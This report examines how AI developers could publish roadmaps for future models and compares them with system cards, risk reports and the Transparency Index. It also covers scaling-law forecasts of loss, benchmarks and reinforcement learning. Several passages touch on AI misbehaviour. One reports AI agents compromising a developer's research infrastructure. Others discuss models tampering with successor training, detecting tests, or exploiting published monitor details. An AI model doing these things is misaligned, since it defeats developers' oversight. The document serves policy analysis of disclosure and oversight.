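# Publishing roadmaps for future AI models: benefits, risks and methods

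## What a model roadmap is

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026. It also aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

A model roadmap is a developer's dated statement of plans and expectations for models it has not yet released. OpenAI's announcement comes close, but it gives only an ability and a date and names no model. An earlier statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fits the definition better. In February 2025 he wrote that the company wanted to do "a better job of sharing our intended roadmap" (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sam Altman reveals roadmap for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5*). He said GPT-4.5 would come next, followed by GPT-5, which would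 absorb a separate model named o3 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). When asked about dates, he answered "weeks / months".

Few developers publish even that much about named models. More often they publish related plans, such as a research goal, a schedule of safety work or a list of old models they plan to retire. These are all forms of forward-looking disclosure, which is any statement a developer makes about future models, whether to the public or in confidence to a government. Retrospective documentation, by contrast, describes a model after training. The best-known kind is the system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

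### The five possible contents

The earliest plans a roadmap can cover are those for training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could share before a large training run (the computation that produces a model). The list includes the run's expected start and end dates, its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP) and a description of the data. It also includes the location and power source of the computing cluster, which teams will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

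A roadmap can also describe expected capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported that its models' score on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. A model at that level could, for instance, write working attacks on well-defended systems. OpenAI gave no probability and named no future model. A planning assumption like this is weaker than a prediction, but it is still of some use to a bank's security team.

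Most people think of a roadmap as a list of release dates. These can be as exact as a day or as loose as an order of releases, like the one Altman gave.

Fourth, a roadmap can describe planned safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk, and to refine them there. Anthropic also keeps a public list of dated safety goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers safety work rather than models.

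The last item is the retirement of older models. Developers are far more exact about this, since a customer's software stops working when the model it uses is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives an earliest retirement date for nearly every active Claude model; for Claude Fable 5.2 it is November 9, 2027. A model can remain available after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its earliest retirement date in October 2026 and was still active in late November. Google's *Gemini deprecations* also lists "earliest" shutdown months for its Gemini models.

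### What the developer knows at each stage

How much a developer could put in a roadmap depends on how far along the model is. The largest companies seldom describe in detail how they develop models, so the clearest account comes from an open project. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the development of six models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with about 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

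Work on a model begins with planning and allocating compute. Pre-training uses most of the computation, so the K2 Team settled the key decisions beforehand with small experiments. It fitted a rule across model sizes to set the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the model. It chose its mix of data by predicting how a full-scale model would score on benchmarks. A developer at this stage therefore has a design, a budget, a schedule and some estimate of the result. Belfield argues that companies already have everything on the list above, so writing it down would cost little compared with the training run. Satellite images can show outsiders the gas turbines beside a data centre, and companies announce their largest infrastructure deals, but neither source shows which model will run where or when. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had committed about $1.4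 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Decoder.

Pre-training comes next. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across an enormous collection of writing and code. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the result a base model, which has general knowledge but is still unrefined. The largest K2 model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team then continued training it on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, a step it calls mid-training, and extended the length of text the model could handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. Throughout training, the developer can compare the model's falling error with a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts error from compute, data or parameters. Belfield cautions that these curves are inexact and that surprises happen during training. Outsiders usually do not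 know that a training run is under way unless a law or an agreement requires the developer to tell a government.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, tool use and other areas, and merged them. It found the remaining gaps only when it tested the merged model, and closed them with another round of training. With its smallest model, a recipe for mathematics training unexpectedly made the outputs lose their variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead. Post-training of the largest model took 13.3 days of running time, excluding pauses, and determined much of what a customer or regulator would want to know about that model.

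Commercial developers also learn important things late. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports that the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training on July 20 after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7 it found preliminary evidence that one of them, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and moved work on Astra into more secure environments. In the following week, the computing hardware assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the share going to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI could not have included any of these events in a roadmap published in June.

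Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, often starts before the public hears of the model. By then the developer has watched its staff use it on real work. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone through such a period. Many researchers count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or writing training data, even if the public can use it too. Outsiders learn about unreleased models from official hints and leaks. They first heard of Mythos through a draft blog post that Anthropic exposed by mistake, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity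 experts rattled*. In June 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had promised staff a significant improvement in the coming GPT-5.6, according to IT之家's *消息称奥尔特曼预估OpenAI明年上市，正筹备GPT-5.6最强模型* (2026).

Some people outside a company know a good deal about a model before its release, usually under terms that prevent them from discussing it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes Google's description of a typical sequence, in which a model goes first to testers inside the company, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small portion of users. Seven developers in that index disclose their release stages. When Anthropic announced Mythos, many of its partner companies had already been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had been discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials.

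When a model is released, anyone can read its system card and, if the release is general, try the model. The next model may follow soon. For example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. At that pace, a six-month roadmap has to cover several models, some of which may still be in planning.

### Plan, forecast, goal, commitment

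People described OpenAI's October 2025 statement about an automated research intern in at least four ways. OpenAI later called the intern a goal. Altman had called it "plausible" in the livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A reporter at The Information called the statement a "very specific prediction", and The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "plans" to develop the system. These words mean different things, so a reader who wants to hold a developer to its statement has to know which one applies.

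- A plan is what the developer intends to do. Example: OpenAI will not release o3 as a separate model (February 2025).
- A forecast is what it thinks will happen, whether or not it wants it to. Example: Anthropic finds it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.
- A goal is a result it will work towards and may miss. Example: OpenAI's research intern by September 2026.
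- A commitment is a promise that others may rely on. Example: Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

A roadmap can contain plans, forecasts, goals and commitments, which fail in different ways. A developer can drop a plan without having been wrong, and a forecast can be wrong even if the developer did everything it intended. Missing a goal may reflect bad luck or too much ambition, but missing a commitment lets down people who acted on it. For example, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, which gave customers exactly the 60 days' notice they were entitled to expect.

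Real documents mix the four. Anthropic describes its safety roadmap as "subject to change", which makes the dated items goals. It also promises there to report whether it meets them, which is a commitment. It expects to have met most of them by the time its systems could automate research. That is a forecast about goals, and it depends on a second forecast about when those systems will arrive.

### Who is listening

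Regulators want to know whether a training run will cross a compute threshold that brings extra scrutiny, and government testing institutes want to know when they will need staff free. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* calls governments' lack of such information a "foresight gap". Independent researchers need time to build tests for abilities that do not exist yet. Customers have to decide whether to build on today's model or wait for the next. Investors read roadmap statements as financial news. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Altman reportedly told staff that the faster AI might begin to improve itself, the stronger the case for listing later.

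Competitors and rival states also read roadmaps. A competitor can use a developer's dates and compute figures to estimate the developer's costs and time a competing launch. A hostile government could try to steal the model or sabotage its training, so it might care more about the cluster's location and security.

Developers can tell these audiences different things. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar split for internal deployment, with summaries for the public and details for regulators or for auditors under non-disclosure agreements. They add that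 a developer could tell regulators first and the public after a short delay. Anthropic publishes its safety roadmap with redactions and gives the full text to its board and all its full-time employees.

Other proposals change what the developer discloses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that companies report reaching a major new capability without explaining how they did it. A government institute could then share this information without naming the company. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, Chan (2025) asks companies to publish the policies they use to decide to scale up, but accepts that they need not share everything about their models.

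Details that help other people prepare often help rivals too, a problem these arrangements reduce but do not remove. For example, a testing institute can use the date on which training will end to reserve staff. Schools and job centres could use it too, which is why Belfield sees a large benefit in making it public. But a competitor can use the same date to bring its own release forward. Confidential disclosure to a government keeps the date from competitors, but also from schools and job centres. Charnock and colleagues point to another risk. If a developer reveals that it has moved much of its compute to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same.

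A warning is most useful when it comes early, but that is also when the developer knows least. Altman changed his February 2025 roadmap less than two months after announcing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reports that in April he said OpenAI would release o3 separately after all and GPT-5 would take a few months more. Combining everything in one system had proved harder than expected, GPT-5 looked likely to be much better than the company had first thought, and OpenAI wanted to be sure it had enough computing capacity to meet demand.

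## How a roadmap compares with documents written after a model exists

After training a model, a developer can measure what it could only guess at in a roadmap. It can publish the results in several kinds of document, which differ in when they appear and in how much of the company's work they cover.

### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, when most machine-learning models did one narrow job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. They wanted developers to publish a page or two with each trained model, describing its intended uses, the data used to test it, and how its accuracy varied with characteristics such as people's age and gender.

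System cards grew out of this idea, but they are much longer and give more space to dangerous abilities. OpenAI published one for its o3 model on launch day in April 2025. The company described the card's contents in the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a questionnaire it answered for researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The card gives scores on coding and language tests and shows how often the model produced forbidden content or invented facts, and how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) worked. It also covers the safeguards and the outside groups that tested the model. For some dangerous abilities, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse requests, so readers can see how much difference the refusals make. The researchers still found gaps. For example, OpenAI named its outside testers but did not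 disclose the terms they worked under or whether anyone had paid them.

A system card covers one model, or a small family, at one moment. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader document, the risk report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that each report covers all of the company's public models, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Much of the content overlaps with system cards, but risk reports also include assessments of overall risk and marginal risk (roughly, what Anthropic adds to the risk that other developers already create), and the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. Anthropic could use a risk report to announce that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and that the company is nevertheless continuing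 its work.

Developers also publish reports on how people have used their models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which included a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A roadmap might have predicted surveillance in general, but it could hardly have included that case. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to think harder about who each disclosure is for and which decisions it might inform.

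### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the broadest measure of what developers publish. It is the latest edition of an annual exercise in which academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens after release.

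The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six more from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores, and this process raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

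The drop in scores between the 2024 and 2025 editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* probably overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 and left it out in 2025, and the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the 2025 edition.

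One indicator, new in 2025, asks whether the company discloses a "forward-looking roadmap for upcoming models, features, or products". Nine of the 13 companies passed. By comparison, only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it.

We can't conclude that model roadmaps are common, because the "or" in that definition lets a company pass by listing forthcoming features without mentioning its next model. The definition also doesn't mention dates or whether earlier plans came true. The researchers give two reasons for the popularity of roadmaps, neither of which has much to do with helping outsiders prepare: some companies are planning a path to human-level AI, and others are trying to attract investors for larger training runs.

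### Five differences

A developer can publish a roadmap before training starts, but a system card appears on release day at the earliest, by which time the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. A risk report may appear well after a model's release if the model came out just after the previous report, though it can also cover a model while only staff can use it.

After training, the developer knows far more because it has test results, a list of safeguards it has built, and eventually some experience of misuse. But developers omit from their cards much that they knew from the start. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for the final run, and eight of the 13 companies met none of the five indicators on the properties of their data. A roadmap that followed Belfield's list, which includes both compute and data, would therefore contain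 facts that most developers never publish.

Outsiders can check a system card by trying the model once the developer has released it, and they sometimes find things the developer missed. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* recounts that OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Checking the numbers in a card is much harder. Two of the 13 companies in the index published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat their capability tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers. Outsiders have nothing to test when a roadmap is published, but if it is specific enough, they can compare it with what happens later.

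Developers have an incentive to slant both kinds of document. An ambitious roadmap can attract investors and keep customers from leaving, and the developer can always explain later that plans changed. In a system card, the developer is tempted to give more space to abilities than to dangers. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four published timely risk results. According to the index, strong capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue. Safety rules can add to the problem. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason to avoid that finding. Anthropic gave this as one justification for changing the policy, according to Williams and Freund.

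A system card is published too late to influence whether or how the developer trains the model, and usually too late to influence the decision to release it. It can still help a customer decide whether to buy or a government decide whether to intervene, and it can affect the next model. A roadmap can reach people while the developer is still choosing how much compute to use, who will test the model and what safeguards to build. But those people have to act on weaker evidence, and some of them will prepare for a model that never appears.

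### The o3 card, six months earlier

The o3 card is a good test of how much of a system card a developer could have written in advance, partly because OpenAI changed its plans for the model before releasing it. The table lists eight facts from the card and the release, with what OpenAI could have stated about each in October 2024. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what its staff expected then, so the confidence levels are judgements based on the kind of fact involved.

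| Fact in April 2025 | What OpenAI could have stated in October 2024 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement risks | That it would test for biological and cyber risks; it revised its list of categories shortly before release | High for the subjects, low for the exact categories |
| Two government institutes and several private groups tested early versions | That it intended to give such groups early access | High |
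| OpenAI trained the model to put system instructions above those of developers and users | The same, as a training plan | High |
| A monitor caught 98.7% of dangerous biology requests in a test | That it would build a monitor, with a target | Moderate for the monitor, low for the figure |
| A version without refusals solved 71% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | A wide range | Low |
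| The model averaged 88.8% on a general knowledge test in 13 languages | A fairly narrow range, since scores that high have little room to rise | Moderate |
| The model stayed below the "High" risk threshold in every category | A probability | Moderate |
| OpenAI released o3 as a separate model | A plan that might well have changed | Low |

OpenAI could have written the rows about procedure with some confidence before the model existed, because it decides whom to invite and how to train. It could not have reported the measured results until later. Even the monitor's 98.7% is less certain than it looks, because the four misses OpenAI reported imply a test of only about 300 dangerous requests.

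The last row shows a risk with any plan, which is that it can change. In February 2025, two months before it released o3, OpenAI was still saying publicly that the model would not come out separately. A roadmap from October could have described the company's intentions honestly and still misled anyone waiting for o3.

The risk threshold matters most to governments and biosecurity experts. A statement in October that o3 had, say, a 20% chance of reaching "High" would have been useful to them six months before the card appeared. But that estimate would have been easy to get wrong. OpenAI, for example, saw signs of "critical" cyber abilities in Astra only after it had started preparing the model for release.

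### Late and missing cards

All of this assumes that the developer publishes its card on time. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all "new significant model public releases". Some people argued that this promise did not require a company to publish the report on release day. Transformer replied that outsiders had still spent weeks not knowing whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

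If the model had been dangerous, the public would have learned of it after the danger had begun. Another weakness in the promise is that the company decides which of its models are "significant".

The 2025 index captured only one of these failures. It scored Google on Gemini 2.5, and Google was not among the four companies that published risk results at release. It scored OpenAI on o3, which had a card on launch day, so the missing card for GPT-4.1 did not lower OpenAI's score. An index that covers only one flagship model per company can easily miss this sort of lapse.

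Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a system card when they deploy a model, so that companies could not quietly drop what was then a voluntary practice as models became more powerful. It also proposed making it illegal for a company to lie about whether it was following its own safety framework. California's SB 53 has since required frontier developers to publish a report when they release a model.

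Disclosure by leading developers has improved. In 2026 Charnock and colleagues, citing documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, described it as standard for frontier developers to report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests relevant to automating AI research, when they release a model. Anthropic also published detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. But more information is also going privately to governments and other recipients. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot build the kind of trust that public disclosure can.

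### Release dates or fixed dates

It makes sense to tie a document to a model's release because everyone can see when a release happens. Observers knew that Google's results were late because people were already using the model. Customers also need the information more at release than two months later. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, the developer would update the card whenever it substantially revised the model.

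Release week is a bad time to do careful work, however, because deploying a model is complicated and AI companies are usually in a hurry. If a company must finish a document before it can launch a model, staff will finish it on time even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers will drop other work to help. Each new requirement that legislatures add to the card increases the rush.

Release is also the wrong trigger for safety duties meant to address some of the largest risks, because those risks can arise earlier. A thief can steal a model before the public has heard of it. A model with access to the company's code can damage that code, or tamper with the training of its successor, while only staff are using it. A company that keeps its best model to itself never triggers a duty tied to release. If every safety duty falls due at release, people may also start to treat a model as harmless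 until then.

Requiring the document when a model is first used internally would create the same rush at an earlier point. Companies would also fight hard against having to describe every model before announcing it.

A company that reports on fixed dates, such as every quarter, can work at a steadier pace and cover all the models it is running, released or not. But customers have to wait longer for the information, so OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 launches in September and October 2026 could all have fallen between two quarterly reports. A rule could instead give developers a month to report after each release, but Google might then have complied even though it went weeks without reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is probably better to publish a short card with the main risk results on release day and a fuller report at regular intervals. Anthropic already does something close to this by publishing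 both system cards and risk reports.

Between regular reports, a company is in effect using evidence about its last model to judge the safety of the next. This is reasonable as long as progress is fairly smooth and the safeguards are stronger than the last model required, ideally strong enough for anything the company might train in the next six months. But to know whether they are that strong, the company has to estimate what it might train in that time, which is the same forecast it would need for a roadmap. And if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, quarterly reports will be too infrequent.

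### Models in internal use

A model that a company already uses but has not released falls between the two cases. The developer can test it, as it would for a system card, but for the public, who cannot, a description of it is often news about a future product.

Charnock and colleagues set out what developers should disclose about models in internal use, in four categories.

To describe capabilities, the developer would say whether the internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, how it scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and broadly how its abilities differ from those of public models. It would also give the share of internal computing used to run internal models. Outsiders could then spot sudden jumps in capability and judge how fast AI is taking over research. However, competitors could also learn of a new pre-training run well before release. The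 benchmarks are also difficult to run reliably, and the strongest models may already score near the maximum. Summary figures would reveal less. Anthropic has already reported one such figure, an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff from using Mythos Preview.

**Usage** covers the tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These details would help outsiders estimate how bad an accident could be, but they could also reveal valuable working methods or attract criticism if the model has a lot of freedom. Charnock and colleagues admit that even a carefully worded summary could alarm a regulator, though the regulator would presumably consider that a benefit.

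**Safety mitigations.** Developers would describe how they monitor the model and whether they have tried to defeat their own monitors. They would also publish results from tests of misaligned behaviour, including whether the model can tell when someone is testing it. Outside experts can use these details to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But an attacker or a misaligned model could use the same details. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate training methods, which a developer can usually describe publicly without exposing a specific weakness, from the workings of particular monitors, which it should share only with people it trusts.

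The last category, **governance**, covers who can use the model, what they may not do with it and how the company responds to incidents. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before making the model widely available to staff. Disclosure can backfire in this category. A company that must publish what it finds may avoid looking too closely at its own practices, and a company that reads about a rival's weaker rules may use them to excuse its own.

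For a developer unwilling to answer everything, the paper picks out four items that it considers valuable and cheap:

- the worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it plans to respond
- the broad differences between its internal and public models
- the safeguards on its internal models
- the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how

A developer could put these answers in its next system card, which would be convenient but would leave out internal work unrelated to the model being released. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. They have not settled what counts as significant, but one proposal they discuss would have a company report again whenever something undermines its safety case, meaning its published argument that the model is safe enough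 to use. The report's length would depend on how much had changed. If little had changed in a quarter, the company would need to do little more than confirm that the old argument still holds.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that verification is the weakest part of their proposal, because an outsider who cannot use the model has little way of telling whether the developer has played down its risks. They nevertheless think developers have only a weak incentive to mislead, because written reports create a record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. This seems optimistic, since the record helps only if somebody eventually learns the truth, which may never happen if the model stays inside the company.

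Anthropic's risk reports also get limited outside scrutiny. Anthropic guarantees an independent review only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and it has released a heavily redacted report. Williams and Freund, who on balance welcome the reports, say that in the meantime Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models. In May 2026 METR published the resulting assessment, the first to cover internal-deployment risk across several companies.

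## How well a developer can predict its next model

Developers can predict some facts about their next model much better than others. Training compute is the easiest to predict, followed in order by training loss, benchmark scores, specific dangerous capabilities and the release date.

### Compute and training loss

A developer chooses how much compute to use, so it can state a figure before training starts, while outsiders have to guess. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in EU law, by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They had two estimates of how fast the world's AI computing was growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and used a weighted average of about 4.1. They also had to assume what share of a year's training compute the largest run would use, and allowed anything from 5%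 to 50%. A developer planning its own run doesn't have to guess either number, but its figure can still be wrong if chips arrive late or if it holds the run back, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A scaling law for loss often has the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is training compute and the developer fits a, b and c to smaller runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer spent, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

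Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and gets losses of 2.45, 2.30 and 2.18. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.15 and the second by 0.12, which is four fifths as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by four fifths as much as the one before, so the next two cut it by 0.096 and 0.077. The developer therefore predicts a loss of about 2.01 at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of its largest test. The floor, c, is 1.70.

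If the third loss had been 2.19, the same calculation would predict a loss of 2.05 at 10^24 FLOP. A difference of 0.01 in one small run would thus change the prediction by more than 0.04, over half the reduction in loss expected from the last tenfold increase in compute. This is partly why developers fit these curves to many runs.

Real exponents are small. In a 2020 fit by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, with no floor on the loss, loss was proportional to compute to the power of −0.050, according to kube-dojo's *The Scaling Laws*. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Researchers have since argued over the details of such fits. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) re-examined Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. They found three possible readings of its parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, but concluded that developers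 could still rely on its advice.

The most famous forecast of this kind was OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a curve of the form above to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and it was very close to the actual loss. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

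The Marin project registered a forecast in advance for the largest model in Delphi, its series of open models. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOP to train. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 300 times less compute than the run itself, according to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. This is strong evidence that the method works, though at a modest scale. By April 2025, two public models had already been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, over a thousand times as much compute.

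### Benchmark scores

Developers find it harder to predict how well a model will write code or answer biology questions than to predict its loss. A bank or a ministry would rather know about these abilities, because it can do very little with a loss figure.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It grouped the problems by difficulty and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. Most of the predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on a task where earlier models had got worse as they grew, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted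 a further decline.

Later researchers have measured the errors more systematically. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted one curve per benchmark:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α vary by benchmark. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested them on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. It was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kumar and Manning estimate that frontier training runs grow four to five times larger each year, so 6.7 times is a little over a year's growth.

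Krajewski and colleagues had to leave out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because their results were too noisy. This is a serious limitation, since people most want forecasts for abilities that today's small models lack. In the Delphi series, models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score close to chance, even though the probability they assign to the right answers rises steadily as compute increases. Marin's team therefore predicts these probabilities from compute, then predicts the score from the probabilities. Krajewski and colleagues found that errors build up over the two steps and that predicting the score directly worked better.

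van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a neat way round the problem. They gave small models part of a worked solution, so that the models got some questions right. With half the words of the solution hidden, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without help, the models stayed near zero until 10^22. The researchers then fitted a single curve to compute and the amount of help together, and read off the prediction for a large model with no help at all.

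Their best result used a variant in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. Using models of at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of its true value, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

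Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the researchers chose cases that suited the method, excluding families in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. Half of the forecasts also missed by more than 4.3 points, which on a hard test can separate a useless model from a useful one.

Once training starts, a developer can also base predictions on the new model's own results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that learned from public training records how accuracy tends to change during training. The network's predictions had an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for conventional curves.

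A developer should publish a range with any predicted score, and the range should depend on the benchmark. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% intervals based on two public leaderboards. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score, but some were much wider than others. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores themselves, so collecting more data would not narrow the intervals much.

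### Why post-training weakens the forecast

Most of these methods start from pre-training compute, which accounts for a shrinking share of a model's quality. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Yet this training taught the model to reason, so a forecast based only on total FLOP would have missed the main change. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

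Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one and settled on an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The model's results followed the curve closely. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points for the ceiling.

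The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve shows only how well the model will do on similar problems. It also applies only to a fixed training recipe. When the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A forecast of the ceiling published before that change would have been nine points too low, essentially because of rounding errors. The researchers also found that methods that look better in small experiments can do worse in large ones.

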